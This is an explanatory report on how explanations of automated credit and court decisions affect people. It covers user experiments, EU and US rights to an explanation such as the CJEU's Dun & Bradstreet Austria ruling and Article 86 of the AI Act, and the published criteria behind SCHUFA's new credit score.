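Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer worked out from this that few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up question. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

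Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, far more than they raised people's. Part of this difference may arise because the test let the models answer that there was too little information to make a prediction. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human participants.

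Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations can help users understand a model better. The human results support this only weakly. A user who feels much surer of a prediction that is hardly more accurate may check the model's answers less often.

### Mistaking correlations for causes

People often use counterfactual statements to talk about causes. If someone says that a runner would have won had she taken a different painkiller, we understand that the painkiller she took made her lose. A counterfactual explanation of a model's prediction has the same form, but may describe only a correlation the model learned. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people mistake such correlations for causes.

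In the first experiment, 93 adults in the UK and Ireland imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were more likely to be effects, such as renting a penthouse, or irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups:

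- 30 people heard nothing about AI.
- 31 people learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- 32 people also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated whether they would expect employees with that factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. Someone who understands the difference between correlation and causation should rate a penthouse high on the first question and low on the second.

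People who read the explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (p < .001 for both comparisons). But their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .36). The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, without changing what they associated with a high salary.

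The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation (η² = .03). Explanations made no significant difference to recommendations about education or whether to work in the public or private sector, probably because people already thought these affect pay.

### Whether a warning helps

Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and showed half of them a note at the start and again before the questions. The version for people who saw explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations, not what causes higher salaries.

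Without the note, explanations again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone did (p = .02). Among people who saw explanations, the note weakened recommendations (p = .01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

That level was still higher than for people who had heard nothing about AI. Even when both groups read a note about correlation, people who saw explanations gave stronger recommendations than those who heard nothing about AI (p = .002). In this experiment, unlike in the first, the prediction alone strengthened recommendations.

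The note made people more cautious, lowering their recommendations for almost all the factors. But it couldn't show them that a degree is more likely than an office plant to raise Tom's salary, because that takes causal knowledge, which the AI system in the story didn't have.

A loan applicant with the same confusion might believe that opening extra card accounts has made her better able to repay, and take out a loan she can't afford.

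### Whether people act on advice

Most search methods look for the smallest change because they assume that people are more likely to make it. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) tested this assumption in user experiments. Participants' willingness to accept advice did not depend on how large a change it required. They were most likely to act on the advice when the change was among the smallest, but equally likely to act on all larger changes. If this holds more widely, reducing a large change to a medium-sized one may not make people more likely to act on it.

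These are responses to hypothetical advice. No published field study appears to have given recourse advice to people whom a lender or employer had actually refused, then recorded who acted on it and who succeeded. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) calls the lack of rigorous testing with people a fundamental gap in the field. Its research began with a pilot study of 20 crowd-workers.

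### Trust and appeals

An explanation can also affect whether someone accepts a decision. In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives these averages on seven-point scales:

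| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling respected accounted for an estimated 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The experiment varied the explanations but not how respectfully the court treated people, so this estimate depends on assumptions about what else the explanations changed.

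Everyone in the previous study lost their case. Pfeuffer and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 929 participants judged AI systems that allocate resources, and they varied both the result and the amount of transparency. Getting a favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people trusted the system and considered it fair.

### When the explanation is wrong

Fewer appeals are good if the decisions are right, but an explanation that persuades someone not to appeal a wrong decision may leave the mistake in place. The average intention to appeal doesn't show which is happening.

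Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds. Without explanations, 60% of people appeal. With them, 45% do:

| Situation | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against correct decisions | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 40 |
| Explanations reassure everyone equally | 45 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 55 |
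| Explanations help people spot mistakes | 80 of 100 | 370 of 900 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same total number of appeals but very different numbers of mistakes. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to include some wrong decisions and compare how often people appeal against correct and wrong decisions.

An AI judge can make mistakes that the losing side would have good reason to challenge. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on a study in which Oisin Suttle and David Lillis found that an AI judge can "be talked into a verdict", "sometimes to a striking degree". Someone who loses because the other side argued more skilfully may need an appeal even if the court's explanation sounds reasonable.

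One reply is that explanations are worth giving regardless of their effect on appeals because, according to Marius Claudy, one of the Dublin researchers, they signal that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. A person may deserve to know why she lost even if she has no grounds for appeal and could do nothing differently.

This is a good reason to give people explanations, but only true ones, because false explanations could make people feel just as respected while hiding the grounds on which they might contest the decision. People also seem to care about more than respectful treatment. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. A hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. The preference for human judges seemed to come mainly from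 beliefs that they would reach more accurate results and consider cases more thoroughly.

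## What the law entitles a person to ask

A refused applicant may want to ask the lender four questions, and the main EU and US rules cover some of them better than others. The last column shows possible answers for the applicant who earns 1 and spends 0.5.

| Question | Closest legal duty | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors counted? | Regulation B (US); Article 86 of the AI Act (EU) | Your income |
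| How did you reach the result? | Article 15 of the GDPR and consumer-credit law (both EU) | We subtract your expenditure from your income and require at least 1 |
| What change would have altered it? | No duty, but the EU's top court has suggested it as a form of explanation | An income of 1.5 would have been enough |
| What should I do next? | Only a duty to let people challenge the decision | You can ask for a person to review it |

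### Which factors counted

In the US, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender must name each factor but need not explain how it counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she moved too recently.

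The commentary describes two ways for a lender with a points-based score to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods are feature attributions with different baselines, and they can produce different reasons.

Suppose people who only just pass earn 1.2 and spend 0.2 on average, while applicants as a whole earn 2 and spend 0.8. The refused applicant earns 0.2 less and spends 0.3 more than people who only just pass, so by that comparison expenditure is the main reason for her refusal. Compared with applicants as a whole, she earns 1 less but also spends 0.3 less, so income is the only reason. A letter giving either explanation would seem to comply with the law.

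The lender must give its real reasons. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for turning her down, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. She can then check whether the lender had the right car. But an accurate list may contain nothing she can change, and many of the lists that Cheon and colleagues tested contained no single feature that would have got the person approved if it were changed.

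### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

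Credit agencies could avoid this by saying that they only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision, while the lender might not know how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The person can then ask the agency for an explanation.

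### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It lost in 2019 but gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

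The little information she had received was also puzzling. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had shown her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency would have to disclose:

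- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

### What counts as meaningful information

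The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The agency has this duty even if its system is complicated.

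The agency doesn't necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm, which the expert asked for, but it has to make its explanation understandable, and a formula with a list of values might not be. The lender with the one-line rule could probably comply by stating the rule, since "income minus expenditure must be at least 1" is already concise.

The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the agency may have used one assessment for the operator and shown her another. If so, it has to explain how it reached the first one and why the results differ. An explanation based on a simpler stand-in model, such as LIME's, could face the same objection if the stand-in fits the original model poorly, because it would describe a procedure that nobody applied.

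The judges tied the right to an explanation to Article 22, which allows a person to give her point of view on a decision and contest it. She can't do either effectively if she doesn't know the reasons for the decision. The judges didn't say that the explanation has to help her get a better result next time.

### Telling people what would have changed the result

One paragraph of the judgment allows the Vienna court to find that, for profiling like CK's, it is enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues proposed for automated decisions in 2017.

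The judges presented this as one option and left the Vienna court to decide whether it was enough. They also did not say how to choose the change. An agency could mention the nearest one, the easiest one or several, and its advice could be very different depending on which it chose.

The change is also only to the data. The judgment does not require a lender to work out how a better-paid job would affect the applicant's spending.

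A statement of what would have changed a decision may be well suited to contesting it, even if the person could not have made the change. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish case in which a man asked why an automated system had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. This was useless as advice, but it gave him strong grounds for a discrimination complaint. A method that searched only for changes he could make would have missed both facts.

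### Trade secrets and gaming

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

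So CK may never see the formula, but someone independent can check whether the agency's account of it is true. This check could matter a great deal for a counterfactual explanation, because an applicant without access to the model has no other way to test it.

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, takes a similar position on gaming in draft guidance from April 2026. PPC Land reports that an organisation may shorten its explanation if there is a concrete and demonstrable risk that people will manipulate the system, but it may not refuse to explain. It must say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain. A vague worry about its economic interests does not justify a shorter explanation.

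### Consumer-credit law and the AI Act

EU countries have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant's creditworthiness, she can ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay, explain how to contest the decision if it used automated processing, and refer her to debt advice where appropriate.

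These rights apply when automation is only part of the assessment, so the applicant doesn't have to show that the decision was solely automated. Beyond that, they add little to the content of an explanation. According to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official publications, a proposed national rule that uses the phrase "clear and comprehensible explanation" is the same in substance as Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR.

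Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides its own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where no other EU law provides this right.

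The right's start date is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses whose obligations moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amending text on EUR-Lex postpones only three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

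On a literal reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which credit models are high-risk won't apply until December 2027, so an applicant who relied on it before then would have an uncertain case.

Under another amended article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the systems' designs later change significantly. A private lender that kept an old model might therefore not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

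In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to apply the standard from CK's case to Article 86. It also asks that companies explain decisions without waiting for a request, and give reasons if they refuse to explain one. Article 86 may not change much for borrowers, who can already use the GDPR and the credit directive. It could matter more to job applicants, because employers often use a score but leave the final decision to a person.

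The GDPR's safeguards may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the regulation's rules on automated decisions in a separate omnibus law. The Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal (2026), reported in May that experts thought this went beyond the technical adjustments such laws are meant to make.

### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA, the agency in the 2023 case, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Opening a current account or signing a phone contract routinely involves a credit check. SCHUFA had long treated its formula as a secret.

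In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that replaced about 250 attributes with 12 published criteria, each worth a certain number of points. The total runs from 100 to 999, and higher is better. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, notes that people can see the criteria behind their score and even calculate it themselves. The criteria include missed payments, recent applications for accounts and credit cards, the age of a person's oldest bank contract, and how long they have lived at their current address. SCHUFA says the criteria do not include age, sex, origin or name, the consumer-finance publisher Biallo (2026) reports.

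The following invented points illustrate what someone could do with such a scale. They are for a woman who has applied for several credit cards in the past year, and all other criteria stay the same.

| Criterion | Now | After a year with no applications | After a year in which she switches banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent applications | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 40 | 55 | 5 |
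| Other criteria | 590 | 590 | 590 |
| Total | 640 | 705 | 635 |

She can trace every point in her score. If she makes no applications, her score rises by 65 points, 50 for making no applications and 15 because her bank contract gets older. If she closes her account and opens one at a cheaper bank, her score falls by 5 points. The switch counts as an application and resets the age of her oldest contract. She can work this out without a causal model because both effects follow from the definitions of the criteria.

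She has much less control. She can stop applying for cards, but she can't make a bank contract older except by waiting, or undo a payment she missed last year. Leaving age out of the formula doesn't remove its influence, because a 20-year-old can't have had a bank contract in her own name for 15 years. If a lender's cut-off is high enough, some young people's refusals could be fixed predictions even though everyone can read the formula.

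A person also can't tell from the published points what the lender will do. A bank chooses its own cut-off and can add information, such as income, that SCHUFA doesn't record. The woman could calculate that her score is 705 without knowing whether that is enough.

The points also don't show what would make her better able to repay. Moving to a cheaper flat would leave her with more money each month, but it would also reset the time at her current address, which could lower her score. If a short time at an address is usually a sign of instability and not itself a cause of missed payments, her score could fall even though she had become more likely to repay.

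Complaints have continued since the reform. In June 2026, vzbv reported on complaints about the transparency of the new scoring.

### Models too opaque to explain

SCHUFA could make its score traceable by replacing it with a simpler one. An organisation that wants to keep a complex model has to find another way to explain it. The AP's draft guidance, which was open for comment until 26 May 2026, arranges models on a scale from insightful to opaque. Its example of an insightful model prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. According to PPC Land's description of the draft, such models are easy to explain because the output changes in proportion to the input, it always changes in the same direction, and few factors interact.

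For more complex models, the AP discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, but cites an interdisciplinary study that found none of these techniques explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Organisations may have to add other information. For the most opaque models, the AP believes no technique currently gives a sufficient explanation. Before using such a model for automated decisions, an organisation must therefore establish whether it will be able to explain them.

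The draft rejects asking a language model to explain itself. If a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer but not described how it produced it. The AP reasons that a model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. Experiments by Mayne and colleagues support this caution, since the tested models often failed to predict which small change would flip their own answers. The experiments don't prove that no model could do this.

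The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. A lender knows exactly what its own model does with an income of 1.5, so it can describe the model without such words. But an honest forecast of what a raise will do for one applicant would need them.

### Whether any rule requires advice that works

These rules require a lender to explain a decision it has already made. None of them requires it to give advice, let alone advice that works. BEUC wants explanations to be "actionable", by which it means that people should be able to spot a breach of the law and complain about it. Under the right to a review in consumer-credit law, the lender looks at the same application again and may still refuse it.

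An explanation must accurately describe the decision procedure, so an agency that misreports which data it used breaks the law. But the law doesn't require the factors in that procedure to be causes of repayment. The closest Regulation B comes to such a requirement is its rule that lenders using age as a predictor in a credit score must have a statistically sound scoring system. A system can meet that standard with correlations alone.

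There are reasons for the law to stop short of making lenders guarantee results. Such a duty would make them responsible for effects they usually can't predict, and might stop them from updating their models. A narrower duty would be more practical, such as requiring a lender to say whether its statement describes only a change in the data, and how long it will keep using the same model.

Without such a duty, the applicant bears the risk. Suppose the lender tells her that an income of 1.5 would have been enough, and she takes the better-paid job in the more expensive city. Her expenditure rises too, so the lender refuses her again. Because its first explanation was true, she would probably have no claim against it for the move.
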